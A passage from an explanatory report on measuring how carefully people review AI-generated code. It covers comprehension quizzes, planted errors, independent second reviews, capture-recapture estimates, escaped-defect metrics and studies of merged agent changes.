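The reviewers average 67.5 percent, which looks respectable until one sees that people who never opened the code average 50 percent. Most of the useful information is in the second question. Let *S*, *R* and *C* be the scores of the summary-only group, the reviewers and the close readers. If a share *x* of the reviewers read closely and the rest relied on the summary, then

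*R* = *x* × *C* + (1 − *x*) × *S*

and therefore

*x* = (*R* − *S*) / (*C* − *S*)

For the second question, *x* is 30/75, or 40 percent. Real reviewers also read partially, so *x* is better understood as the amount of close reading that would produce the observed score.

Small tests give imprecise estimates. With 40 reviewers and 40 summary-only colleagues, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 30-point difference runs from about 12 to 48 points. Even if the close readers' score were known exactly, *x* could be anywhere from 16 to 64 percent. A team would have to pool results from many changes for a precise estimate, and one wrong answer is little evidence against an individual reviewer.

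### What experiments have found

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to do two tasks in an unfamiliar Python library with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a 14-question quiz without AI. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, gives the average scores as 50 percent for the AI group and 67 percent for the others. The paper also reports the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap was widest on debugging questions, and the AI group didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

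That quiz measured what people had learned about the library, so it is more relevant to gradual skill loss than to any single approval. It also showed differences that a record of who used AI would miss. Four people who only had the AI write the code averaged 39 percent, while two who also asked it questions about the result averaged 86 percent. The groups are tiny, but the results suggest that understanding depends on what people do with the generated code.

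In *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) had 35 participants write one short program themselves, produce another with a chatbot, and read only the task description for a third. The researchers then inserted four faults into each of the first two programs and five into a ready-made version of the third. Participants found 88.5 percent of the faults in their own code, 80 percent in the AI-assisted code and 66.9 percent in the unseen code. Someone reviewing a colleague's change usually hasn't seen the code before either, but these participants knew there were faults to find.

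Their self-ratings were somewhat informative. Each extra point on a five-point scale was associated with about 20 percent less time per fault found. But 18 of the 33 people who gave ratings said they understood both programs equally well, although the whole group did worse on the AI-assisted one.

In two studies, working code was poor evidence of understanding. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a web game with either an agent that edited their files or a chatbot that offered only short, generic snippets. Students with the agent built more accurate games but scored much lower on questions about their own code. How well a game worked was almost unrelated to how well its maker understood it. In *Faster but Not Wiser*, Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to an existing application. The students passed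 an average of 7.2 out of 13 tests with GitHub's Copilot and 4.2 without it. Their comprehension scores were 48 percent with Copilot and 52 percent without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. One student passed all 13 tests with Copilot but scored 5 out of 15 for comprehension.

Reviewing habits may also affect comprehension. Among Balepur's agent users, the seven who accepted edits file by file averaged 78 percent on comprehension, compared with 62 percent for the six who let edits through automatically by sending another prompt. The first group also knew more about web programming beforehand, which could explain part of the gap.

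In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), twenty students scored almost the same on quizzes about code they had read with AI help (an average of 3.22 out of 4) and code they had read alone (3.23). But about half the quizzes earned full marks, so they were too easy to reveal much about differences in understanding. Roughly a quarter of the students described letting the AI's explanation replace reading the code, which is the behaviour a reviewer test most needs to detect.

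These experiments are small and rely heavily on students. Three of the five used models much less capable than current ones, and most tested the people who had produced the code. None measured whether reviewers who pass a comprehension test later stop more flawed changes at work.

### Cost, borrowed answers and memory

Testing every approval would add to the overload that causes shallow review, but testing a sample takes much less time. A team with 50 reviewer-hours and 800 changes a week could test 20 approvals at five minutes each and give the same questions to colleagues who have read only the summaries. This would take 200 minutes, or about 7 percent of the team's review time. Language models have also made the questions easier to write. Balepur and colleagues had one fill in question templates for each student's code, and in a manual check of 40 questions, every marked answer was correct.

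Questioning reviewers about a sample of changes shows how well they generally understand what they approve, but not whether they understood a particular change outside the sample. Some changes therefore deserve a question every time. In *Agentic Code Review*, Osmani suggests basing the amount of review on how much damage a failure would do, how long the code will stay in use and how many people need to understand it. A team could use the same criteria to choose which changes to always ask about.

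Reviewers can also have an AI answer for them. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35 percent of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway, and about 25 percent still did in the second, despite stricter warnings. The researchers then moved to a platform where they could check screen recordings. A workplace can avoid that surveillance by asking in a short conversation and changing the input as it goes: "What if the second order cost $21?" (The code would keep both payments.)

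Banning AI from the review itself would make less sense. Of the developers Newman and colleagues asked about using AI for review, 79 percent said they used it to understand changes. A reviewer who learns from an AI how the code treats two equal payments understands that behaviour, but will beat the summary-only group without having read the code. In that case the score measures understanding rather than reading. If the AI's explanation was wrong, checking the reviewer's prediction against the running code will reveal the error.

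The objection about memory has better evidence. Oertel's participants attributed 59 percent of the faults they found in their own code to remembering the original, compared with 34 percent in the AI-assisted code. Balepur's agent users did worse at recalling names, recognising snippets and stating what code was for, but showed no clear deficit in predicting what would happen if the code changed. Of these abilities, prediction is the closest to what a reviewer needs. Someone who understands the code's behaviour could therefore fail a test of function names. Comparing reviewers with people who saw only the summary wouldn't correct this, since those people can't recall the names either. It is better to leave the relevant lines on screen and ask the reviewer what they do.

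### Whether strong tests make understanding unnecessary

Engineers already ship machine code that nobody reads, because they trust the compiler that produces it. One view is that a thorough set of automated tests could justify the same trust in an AI agent, and that reading its code line by line would waste time. Newman and colleagues quote an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Even where people still review code, 71 percent of the developers asked said their attention had shifted to higher-level concerns such as design and intent.

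This argument holds that understanding is unnecessary, so Qiao's student with 13 passed tests doesn't refute it. Its weak point is the comparison of an agent to a compiler. A compiler starts from a precise program, while an agent starts from a request that leaves many cases open, and the tests have to settle those cases. For the payment change, a test that submits one request twice will pass, and so will a test with two different amounts. Only a test with two separate $20 orders would expose the problem, and someone has to notice the assumption to write it. An agent that has just made the assumption is unlikely to notice it. *AI-driven Software Development* (2026) warns that code and tests produced in the same model context may share errors.

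Tests from an independent source are much stronger, particularly when the required behaviour is already well defined. A team that has them can reasonably stop asking reviewers about individual lines, as long as it records that nobody read the code. Someone still has to understand what the tests cover, so the team can ask reviewers about that instead. For the payment change, it could ask a reviewer to describe a batch of payments that the tests don't cover.

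## Planted errors and independent second reviews

Override rates, reading times and comprehension tests give only indirect evidence of the catch rate *h*. An organisation can estimate it directly by planting known flaws in the work and counting how many the reviewer catches, or by asking a second person to look for flaws the first reviewer missed.

### Planting an error without shipping it

A planted error should look like ordinary work to the reviewer. Someone outside the review team prepares the flawed items, keeps a sealed list of them and adds them to the queue at irregular times. If the team labels its AI-written changes, the planted ones need the same label, because labels can affect how long reviewers look at code. In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) gave 32 practitioners human-written code to review and labelled some passages as AI-generated.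 The reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, up to 60 percent longer when the code was complex.

The log should record the reviewer's objections as well as the decision, so that a planted security hole doesn't count as caught when the reviewer missed it and rejected the code only over a variable name.

A planted error is safest when it exists only on the reviewer's screen. In Anthropic's test of permission prompts, only the displayed command was dangerous, so approving it did no damage. Planting errors in pull requests is riskier because colleagues can merge the requests or build on them. The merge system therefore has to block everything on the sealed list, whatever the reviewer decides.

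Choosing which errors to plant takes the most judgement. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 issues in 12 small programs for an experiment with 29 developers, described in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*. They were guided by a published taxonomy of what reviewers find, and they avoided bugs that crash the program, since an author would normally fix those before asking for a review. One planted bug made a hexadecimal converter use base 8 instead of 16. For research papers, reporting guidelines can be used as a source of possible faults. *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts as a teaching tool for residents* describes adding ten errors to each of five published articles, with the journal's and authors' permission, partly by breaking such guidelines.

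Any reviewer will look good if the planted errors are easy to find. In *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), the AI model Claude caught five textbook bugs, such as a page count that is off by one, in every run. For bugs that took knowledge of a particular business to spot, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0 to 100 percent, depending on the bug and the model. The most useful errors to plant are probably ones that the team's own reviewers have missed before, rewritten so that nobody recognises them.

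### From catches to a catch rate

If reviewers catch *k* of *n* planted errors, their estimated catch rate is *k*/*n*. Catching 12 of 20 gives 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 39 to 78 percent. That rules out pure rubber-stamping, but it is too imprecise to track a team from quarter to quarter. If the same team catches 8 of 20 the next quarter, the drop could easily be chance. Reducing the margin of error to ten points either way takes about 90 planted errors.

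The interval also assumes that every plant is separate evidence. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, tested AI code reviewers repeatedly on the same eight cases. A reviewer that made two passes found the planted defect in 22 of 24 trials, compared with 14 of 24 for a single pass. The difference looked significant (*p* = 0.017, where *p* is the probability of a gap at least this large by chance), but not after Kwon corrected for the repetition (*p* = 0.0625). Similarly, showing four planted bugs to five people gives 20 results but only four separate pieces of evidence about which flaws get through.

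A team that also slips in some items known to be sound can measure the false-alarm rate *f*. With the override rate *r* on ordinary work, the earlier formula can then be solved for the flaw rate:

*p* = (*r* − *f*) / (*h* − *f*)

Suppose reviewers catch 60 percent of the planted errors, stop 3 percent of the sound items and override 6 percent of ordinary submissions. The flaw rate is 3/57, or about 5.3 percent. Reviewers miss 40 percent of those flaws, so about 2.1 percent of all submissions are flawed and get through.

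Planting can also show how many real defects are left in a body of work, a method known as fault seeding. Suppose reviewers find *s* of *S* planted defects and *d* real ones. If real defects are as easy to find as planted ones, reviewers have found the same share of both, so the number of real defects is

*D* = *d* × *S* / *s*

If reviewers find 12 of 20 planted defects and 30 real ones, the estimated total of real defects, *D*, is 50, which leaves 20 unfound. Uncertainty in the catch rate alone puts the number unfound anywhere from about 8 to 48. Poorly chosen plants can distort the estimate as much. If reviewers find 60 percent of the planted defects but only 40 percent of the real ones, there were 75 real defects and 45 remain.

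### Imaginary guns in real luggage

Airport security routinely uses planted errors. Threat image projection, which many countries require, inserts a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a passenger's belongings and records whether the screener reports it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) found in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* that screeners at one European airport caught 88 percent of the projected threats, and they cite earlier figures of about 80 and 90 percent. At many airports, screeners whose performance falls below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening.

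These rates may overstate how well screeners detect real threats, because some of the images look fake. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images. About a third showed a threat in a physically odd position or an implausible place, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. This was true of 65 percent of the images projected onto loose items in trays but only 8 percent of those projected into bags. A screener who spots a pistol because it seems to float gets credit for it, though this reveals little about whether they would find a real one. They may also start looking for floating objects instead of weapons. The researchers still think the system serves its purpose, since most of the images seemed realistic.

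Code reviewers could learn the habits of whoever plants the bugs too, especially if one person writes them all. Ghanem recommends keeping the set of planted flaws confidential and rotating it. But rotation makes it harder to measure how difficult each flaw is to spot. The airport could measure this because it had projected each threat image an average of 376 times over a year. A team of ten developers can't reuse a memorable bug that often.

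Airports also project threats to counter the low-prevalence effect, since projection makes targets more common and gives screeners regular feedback. But this complicates measurement. If 10 of 1,000 changes are flawed and a team adds 20 planted ones, reviewers see 30 flawed changes in 1,020, nearly three times the natural rate. The team is then measuring how well reviewers catch flaws when they see them that often, and the catch rate may fall when the planting stops. The team can keep planting permanently, so that reviewers always work under the conditions it measured, or it can plant so few errors that reviewers hardly notice the increase, and wait much longer for a usable estimate.

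### Errors inserted into medical papers

Medical editors used planted errors to test referees in the 1990s. Peer Review Congress' *1997 Abstracts* includes a trial in which Godlee, Gale and Martyn introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a medical journal had already accepted, then sent it to 420 potential reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on a median of two weaknesses, and nobody mentioned more than five. Reviewers in one group did not know they were part of a study, and their results did not differ significantly from the others'.

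Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, sent three test papers to each of 607 reviewers at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. Each paper had nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 major errors in the three papers respectively, or roughly 30 percent of the major errors. Training some of the reviewers between papers made little difference. A later Cochrane review of ten studies likewise concluded that training may slightly improve reviewers' ability to detect errors.

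These figures are the share of errors that reviewers found, which can differ widely from the share of flawed papers they stopped. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one of the *BMJ*'s unwitting test subjects recalled listing three fatal flaws, calling the paper unpublishable and offering to look more closely if the editors wanted more. That reviewer missed most of the errors but still caught the paper under the definition of *h*.

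Still, reviewers who stopped after seeing enough errors can't account for all the low counts. In Schroter's trial, reviewers who did not reject a paper found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often noticed biased randomisation, a flaw in how a trial assigns its patients to treatments. More than 60 percent of those who rejected a paper identified it, compared with fewer than 40 percent of the rest. Many reviewers were apparently willing to let the paper continue because they had not seen what was wrong with it.

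A planted manuscript takes hours of a referee's unpaid time without giving any journal a usable review. Few researchers have asked referees to do this, and only two of the 22 randomised trials covered by *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* used manuscripts with added errors. Planting errors also reduces trust, particularly if reviewers find out by accident or a manager uses missed bugs to justify a bad appraisal. It seems fairer to announce that some items are planted without saying which, and to tell reviewers their results. Godlee's trial gives some reason to hope that a general announcement wouldn't distort the results much, though it tested only one paper.

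### Bugs planted in AI-written code

*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) reports the most relevant recent experiment. Thirty-six people, most of them intermediate Python programmers, each completed six short tasks with a coding agent. In two tasks, the agent's code had a defect but passed the automated checks. In another two, the code failed the checks and a comment exposed the problem. Participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

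Participants found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 misses, they rated their confidence that the solution met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone to repairing the code.

The catch rate ranged from 8 to 75 percent across tasks. The same reviewers would have looked good if tested with only the easiest of the six defects, and like rubber stamps if tested with only the hardest. Two teams can therefore compare their catch rates only if they plant the same defects.

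Feedback seems to have changed behaviour quickly. Participants fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first three tasks and, after seeing how their solutions had done, 51 percent in the next three. Practice may explain part of that rise. Alertness also seems to fade fast. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one sound task came in between. These numbers are very small, but if the pattern holds, a planted error makes reviewers more careful for only an item or two, and a second one planted soon after the first will overstate how careful they usually are.

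The participants were directing the agent rather than reviewing a colleague's pull request, and the agent's first attempt was wrong in four of the six tasks, far more often than most reviewers would expect at work. Both conditions probably helped them catch defects. But an experienced team might do better than the participants' average, since the seven advanced programmers fixed 57 percent of the silent defects and the six beginners fixed only 17 percent.

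Planted bugs may also differ from the mistakes an AI makes on its own. Ghanem proposes measuring the gap with the coincident-failure ratio, which is the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own flaws divided by their miss rate on flaws from other sources. A reviewer who misses 20 percent of a colleague's bugs but 50 percent of the agent's has a ratio of 2.5. A test using only the colleague's bugs would greatly overstate how well that reviewer checks the agent. To calculate the ratio, a team needs examples of the agent's real mistakes, which it can collect from failed tests and past incidents.

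### Reading approved work a second time

A blind second review uses real flaws, so it avoids the problem of making planted errors realistic. The organisation gives a random sample of approved items to another reviewer, who sees neither the first verdict nor the comments. Including some items that the first reviewer rejected helps, because a second reviewer who knows that every item has already been approved may be less careful.

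Suppose reviewers approve 1,900 of 2,000 submissions, and 40 of the 100 they stop turn out to be seriously flawed. A second reviewer reads 190 of the approved items and finds six with serious flaws. At that rate, about 60 flawed items got through, so the first reviewers caught 40 of about 100 flawed items, or 40 percent. Because six is a small number, the 95 percent interval is wide, running from about 28 to 128 escaped flaws, which puts the catch rate between 24 and 59 percent. The second reviewer will have missed some too. If they catch only 60 percent of the flawed items, the sample contained ten, and the first reviewers' catch rate falls to 29 percent.

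Independent second reviews take a lot of reading when flaws are rare, as rescreening cervical smears does. If one approved item in 100 is flawed, a second reviewer has to read about 2,000 to come across 20 flawed ones, whereas someone planting errors can create 20 directly.

Half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues said they require additional human review for high-risk changes. Choosing changes by risk rather than at random is a sensible use of time, but it doesn't show which errors reviewers miss in changes that nobody considered risky.

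### Two reviewers and the defects neither found

A team can estimate how many defects two reviewers both missed by comparing what each one found. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way, by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many marked ones turn up in the next catch. The method requires both reviewers to read the same version independently, before the author fixes anything.

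Say the work contains *N* defects. The first reviewer finds *n*₁, the second finds *n*₂, and *m* appear on both lists. The second reviewer's catch rate is *n*₂/*N*, which nobody knows. But the first reviewer's list works as a test set, and on it the second reviewer found *m* of *n*₁. If the second reviewer is no better at finding those defects than any others, the two rates are equal:

*m* / *n*₁ = *n*₂ / *N*, and therefore *N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

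If one reviewer finds 12 defects, the other finds 10, and 6 are in common, *N* is 20. Together they have found 16 different defects (12 + 10 − 6), so about four remain unseen. The first reviewer caught an estimated 60 percent of the defects and the second 50 percent. The estimate is sensitive to the overlap. If they had shared five findings instead of six, about seven defects would remain, and if they had shared seven, about two.

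The weak point is the assumption that the defects one reviewer finds are no easier than the rest for the other to find. Some defects are easier than others for everyone, so the two lists overlap more than the assumption implies, which raises *m* and lowers the estimate. The table shows expected results for cases with 20 defects each.

| Situation | Each reviewer finds | Both find | Estimated unseen | Actually unseen |
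|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent reviewers | 12 and 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Ten easy defects (each caught 90% of the time) and ten hard ones (10%) | 10 and 10 | 8.2 | 0.4 | 8.2 |
| Both start from an AI report of eight defects and find two more each | 10 and 10 | 8.3 | 0.3 | 8.3 |

In the last two cases, the method suggests that the work is almost free of undiscovered defects when reviewers have missed about eight.

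The AI example resembles what Tufano and colleagues observed. Some of their developers started with a review written by ChatGPT, which contained an average of 42 percent of the planted issues. Their finished reviews contained a median of 50 percent, the same as for developers who worked without it. The developers given the AI review reported more problems overall but concentrated on the places it had flagged. Together they commented on 371 different lines, compared with 484 for those without it. Today's models would find more of the planted issues, but two reviewers who follow the same tool may still agree only because they both followed it, as conference referees can.

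Using two models instead of two people doesn't guarantee independence either. Ghanem describes an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than expected by chance. In 2026, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated it with 48 programs written by coding agents and again found many shared failures, mostly where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Running the same model again is an even weaker check. In *The Specification as Quality Gate*, five runs on the same faulty function all flagged an assumption about sorting, missed the actual bug and marked the code as correct.

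Reviewers who look for different things cause the opposite error, an overestimate. *AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) found that in reviews of instruction files for coding agents, the strongest AI agents recovered only 1.3 to 3.9 percent of 1,962 concerns that people had raised. If a person raises 50 concerns and an AI raises 40, with two in common, the formula gives an implausible total of 1,000. Using both reviewers helps find problems because each covers what the other overlooks, but the formula is useful only when both look for the same kind of defect.

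Planted errors can test whether two reviewers are independent. Suppose one reviewer catches 60 percent of 40 planted errors and the other catches 50 percent. If their misses are unrelated, 20 percent of the errors (0.4 × 0.5), or 8, should get past both. If 14 get past both, the reviewers share blind spots, and more real defects probably remain than a formula that assumes independence would suggest.

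## Defects that surface after approval

Escaped defects are flaws that pass review and are discovered later. They can cause outages, bug reports or hurried repairs, which most software teams already log. They are the most concrete evidence about review because, unlike planted errors, each one is a real flaw that someone approved. But this evidence comes late, covers only flaws that somebody noticed, and depends on the quality of the work as much as on the reviewer.

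### Four ways to count

Teams can divide the number of escaped defects by the number of approved changes. They can also calculate defect removal efficiency, which is the share of defects found before release out of all those found up to a fixed time after it. The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, and the revert rate is the share of merged changes that the team later undoes. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, long relied on the change failure rate but found that it behaved differently from its other measures. In 2024 it therefore added a rework rate, the share of deployments that are unplanned and respond to a problem in production (RedMonk, 2025).

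Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, 100 of which contain one serious flaw each. Reviewers stop 70 of the flawed changes and approve the other 930 changes, which the team ships in 310 deployments. Within 90 days, 18 of the 30 missed flaws are discovered. They cause 12 failed deployments, and the team reverts nine changes.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Escaped defects per 100 approved changes | 18 / 930 | 1.9 |
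| Defect removal efficiency | 70 / (70 + 18) | 80% |
| Change failure rate | 12 / 310 | 3.9% |
| Revert rate | 9 / 930 | 1.0% |

The reviewers caught 70 percent of the flaws, but defect removal efficiency comes out at 80 percent because 12 of the flaws they missed have not been found yet. The revert rate counts only half of the 18 missed flaws that have been found, since teams often fix a flaw with a new change instead of undoing the old one.

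### Worse work or weaker review

The share of submitted items that are flawed and get through is *p* × (1 − *h*), where *p* is the flaw rate and *h* the catch rate. If a share *s* of those flaws surfaces within the chosen period, the team will count

escaped defects per submitted item = *p* × (1 − *h*) × *s*

In the example, this is 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 1.8 percent. The count would double if the producer made twice as many mistakes, or if reviewers' catch rate fell from 70 to 40 percent. A rise in escapes therefore doesn't by itself show that review has weakened.

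Defect removal efficiency is more useful here because the flaw rate cancels out, leaving *h* / (*h* + (1 − *h*) × *s*). Doubling the flaw rate would leave it at 80 percent, while the drop in the catch rate would lower it to 53 percent. But reviewers can inflate it by logging trivial objections as defects, so the team has to apply the same severity standard before and after release.

Re-reviewing the changes that contained these defects gives more direct evidence. The team gives each change, as it was originally approved, to a careful reader who doesn't know that it failed. The team should also include changes that caused no trouble, because almost any bug looks obvious to someone who knows there was an outage.

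Suppose a careful reader would spot 60 of every 100 flaws, and the other 40 depend on facts that don't appear in the change. At first, reviewers catch 54 of the 60.

| Situation | Flaws submitted | Flaws missed | Missed flaws a careful reader would spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 100 | 46 | 6 (13%) |
| Worse work, same review | 200 | 92 | 12 (13%) |
| Same work, weaker review | 100 | 92 | 52 (57%) |

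Reviewers miss 92 flaws in both of the later cases, but a careful reader would have spotted many of them only in the case where review weakened. The comparison could understate the decline in review if the AI's mistakes became subtler over the same period, since that would lower the figures in the last column.

Anthropic's retrospective test of its automated reviewer resembles such a re-reading. The tool caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents. Those bugs had all passed the company's existing checks, so the ones it caught were evidently detectable before release. The tool may catch more than a third of all bugs, because the sample left out the easier ones that people or tests had stopped. The result doesn't show that the human reviewers were careless, since a tireless program may notice things that a diligent person would miss. It is also hard to judge without knowing how many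 sound changes the tool would have flagged, since a reviewer that objected to everything would have caught every bug.

### Finding the change that caused a defect

Anyone who wants to re-read the faulty change first has to find it. The standard method is SZZ, named after Śliwerski, Zimmermann and Zeller, who published it in 2005. It takes the lines that the bug fix altered or deleted and looks up which earlier change last touched them.

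In the payment example, a developer might fix the bug by adding an order number to the line that sets `key`. If a colleague had only renamed a variable on that line a month earlier, SZZ would attribute the bug to the colleague's change. If the developer instead left that line alone and inserted a new check above it, SZZ would have no changed line to trace and couldn't attribute the bug to any earlier change.

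*SZZBench* (Higo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) tested four SZZ tools, which try to find the change that introduced a bug, in nine configurations on 279 small artificial code histories. PyDriller, a popular tool, correctly identified the changes at fault in 161 of them. A rule that always picked the second change in the history was right in 160, though often in different cases. No configuration solved any of the 17 histories that involved code someone had deleted or failed to write. Artificial histories can't show how often such cases arise in practice. But a reviewer should notice a forgotten check, and a team that relies on these tools may never link the resulting defect to an approval.

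AI agents are much better than rule-based methods at tracing bugs to the changes that introduced them. *Rethinking SZZ Search Strategies* (Kondo, Kondo and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 79 real fixes whose developers had named the change at fault. Six rule-based versions of SZZ found between 42 and 66 percent of those changes, and 24 to 54 percent of the changes they flagged were correct. Claude Code, which could search the project's history freely, found 78 percent, and 77 percent of the changes it flagged were correct. It took about 50 seconds and cost about 17 cents per bug.

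The researchers examined the 22 cases in which Claude Code had disagreed with the developers and found that Claude Code was wrong in six, the developers were wrong in seven, and the other nine had no single right answer. On 67 cases with corrected labels and no such ambiguity, Claude Code scored about 94 percent on both measures.

In four of the ambiguous cases, one change contained a dormant fault and a later change exposed it by using the code differently. The first reviewer had approved code that worked at the time, and the second would have had to read code outside the change to find the fault. Tracing defects back to approved changes can supply material for a blind re-review, but it is a poor basis for deciding which reviewer to blame.

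### Late defects, growing volume and better monitoring

Some flaws take years to surface. *Faults in Linux 2.6* (2014) estimated that the faults it tracked in the Linux kernel had a median lifespan of about two years. *SyzRetrospector* (2024) examined 20 kernel bugs that an automated tester had found, on average, 405 days after they were introduced. For most of that time, the tester couldn't have found them. Some became detectable only after an update to the tester or a change elsewhere in the kernel. Once a bug was detectable, the tester took an average of 74 days to find it.

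According to *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026), Microsoft's November 2026 outage came from a fix shipped in July. The fix contained a bug that froze servers under a certain kind of load, and it was in production for more than three months. Any 90-day window that opened in July had closed by the end of October, before the outage, so the fix would have counted as a success. Microsoft says AI agents had nothing to do with the outage.

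Delays between merge and incident distort the incident rate more when output is growing. Suppose two of every 100 changes cause an incident, always three months after the merge. A team that merges 1,000 changes a month has 20 incidents a month. If coding agents then triple its output, the team still has 20 incidents in the first month, but over 3,000 changes, so it reports 0.7 per 100 instead of 2. The rate appears to fall just as reviewers come under the most pressure. Grouping incidents by the month in which the faulty change was merged, and following every group for the same length of time, corrects this.

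Defect counts are more informative when considered alongside the size of the changes. *Beyond Bug Fixes* (2026) ran a code-quality scanner on 1,210 merged bug fixes by coding agents and found that some agents introduced many more problems than others. Dividing the number of problems by the amount of code changed largely removed these differences.

Better monitoring makes review look worse because it exposes more of the defects that reviewers missed. *SoK* (2026) describes how an automated bug finder for the Linux kernel cleared a backlog of old bugs after it started up in 2017. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in important software within weeks of its release to selected organisations. A company that received a batch of these would see its count of escaped defects jump, however long ago its reviewers had approved the code. A team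 can reduce this distortion by recording how it found each defect and comparing only those that the old tools would also have found.

Many flaws never cause a visible failure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) tested 30 merged changes in which coding agents were supposed to make software faster. Nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of the 28 fixes that came with tests, the tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that the fix had done anything. Nobody files a bug report because a program didn't get faster, and these nine approvals would count as successes in all four measures. Wrong research conclusions can be even harder to notice.

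### What happened to merged AI-written code

Studies that follow agents' code after the merge mostly find that it needs somewhat more repair than human code. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) looked for later pull requests that fixed a flaw in an earlier one. Within 30 days of the merge, 22.9 percent of 4,505 agent changes were followed by a bug fix touching the same file. The researchers then had a language model, checked against human judgements, read each pair, and found that only 4.5 percent of the changes had a later fix that corrected them. Counting every later fix to the same file would therefore have overstated the number of defects that got past review about fivefold.

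Over the period with data on both agent and human changes, 3.7 percent of agent changes and 2.3 percent of human changes needed a fix after being merged. Within the same repositories, the odds were 1.62 times as high for agent changes (95 percent confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Half of the fixes arrived in the first week. For agent changes, the same agent wrote about 70 percent of the fixes. Little that was visible at the merge distinguished the changes that later needed fixing, except that they tended to have taken more commits.

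Reverts give a different ranking of the agents. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, followed merged changes for 90 days.

| Author of the change | Confirmed fix within 30 days (Takerngsaksiri and colleagues) | Revert within 90 days (Kraishan) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Codex | 5.5% | 6.1% |
| Cursor | 5.2% | 11.4% |
| Devin | 3.7% | 14.5% |
| GitHub Copilot | 3.5% | 12.5% |
| Claude Code | 3.2% | 10.5% |
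| People | 2.3% (shorter period) | 11.5% |

Codex's changes had the highest rate of later fixes and the lowest rate of reverts. Both rates could be accurate if projects tend to patch Codex's mistakes but revert Devin's. However, Kraishan identified reverts from the wording of later commits to the file that each change had altered most, so some of those commits may have undone someone else's work on a frequently edited file. That would help explain why human-written changes appear to be reverted five times as often as they are fixed.

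Xia and Miller (2026), in *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, tracked individual lines of code in 182 repositories for up to 13 months. Later changes altered or removed agents' lines about as often as people's, but more of the changes to agents' lines were bug fixes. Within 180 days of the merge, bug fixes had replaced 4.0 percent of agents' lines and 2.7 percent of people's. At any given time, agents' lines were 49 percent more likely to need a correction of some kind, although the confidence interval runs from 5 to 112 percent.

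Projects that merged a larger share of pull requests without review also changed agents' code more often relative to human code. Each ten-percentage-point increase in the unreviewed share was associated with an increase of about 6 percent in that ratio. This is the only finding here that links review directly to what happened later, and it is weak because the measure includes changes made for any reason, including new features, and all six project characteristics in the model together explained only 6 percent of the variation between projects.

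Other choices of method can change the results. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, analysed the same 854,139 lines in 88 ways. When the analysis treated every line as separate evidence, 15 of 22 comparisons across repositories showed that people and agents modified Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three showed this when the analysis accounted for the fact that a single commit can replace thousands of lines in one repository. Code from the more closely supervised agents, mainly Copilot, tended to last longer than human code.

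Rahman and colleagues also reran Xia and Miller's design on their own data and found that the result about corrections depended on how they classified the reason for each change. Such classifiers can mislabel changes. In the group's earlier work, a search for "auth", meant to find security-related changes, also matched the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. This inflated the share of preventive work on agents' code to 29.7 percent, compared with 18.8 percent for human code.

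Two studies with different methods found more bug fixes after agents' changes, although Mazloomzadeh and colleagues did not find more bugs in the changes themselves. The extra repair work is probably real but modest, at least for the agents of 2025. It could come from a higher flaw rate or from lighter review. These studies counted the repairs without re-reading the original changes, so their results don't show which is the cause.

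### Surveys and vendor data

DORA's surveys link AI adoption to less stable software delivery across whole organisations. In 2024, a 25 percent increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2 percent decrease in delivery stability among about 3,000 respondents, TechTarget reports. The 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people measured the effect differently, so the sizes of the two results can't be compared. Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* reports that AI adoption was still associated with more instability, although teams using AI now also delivered more.

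The answers are respondents' own estimates, and the teams that adopt AI fastest may differ in other ways. According to 7ynk3r's *The J-Curve Is Not a Waiting Game* (2026), DORA's 2026 report on the financial return from AI includes a model in which the change failure rate rises from 5 to 6 percent after adoption. At those rates, a team that also doubled its deployments from 100 to 200 would go from 5 failures to 12.

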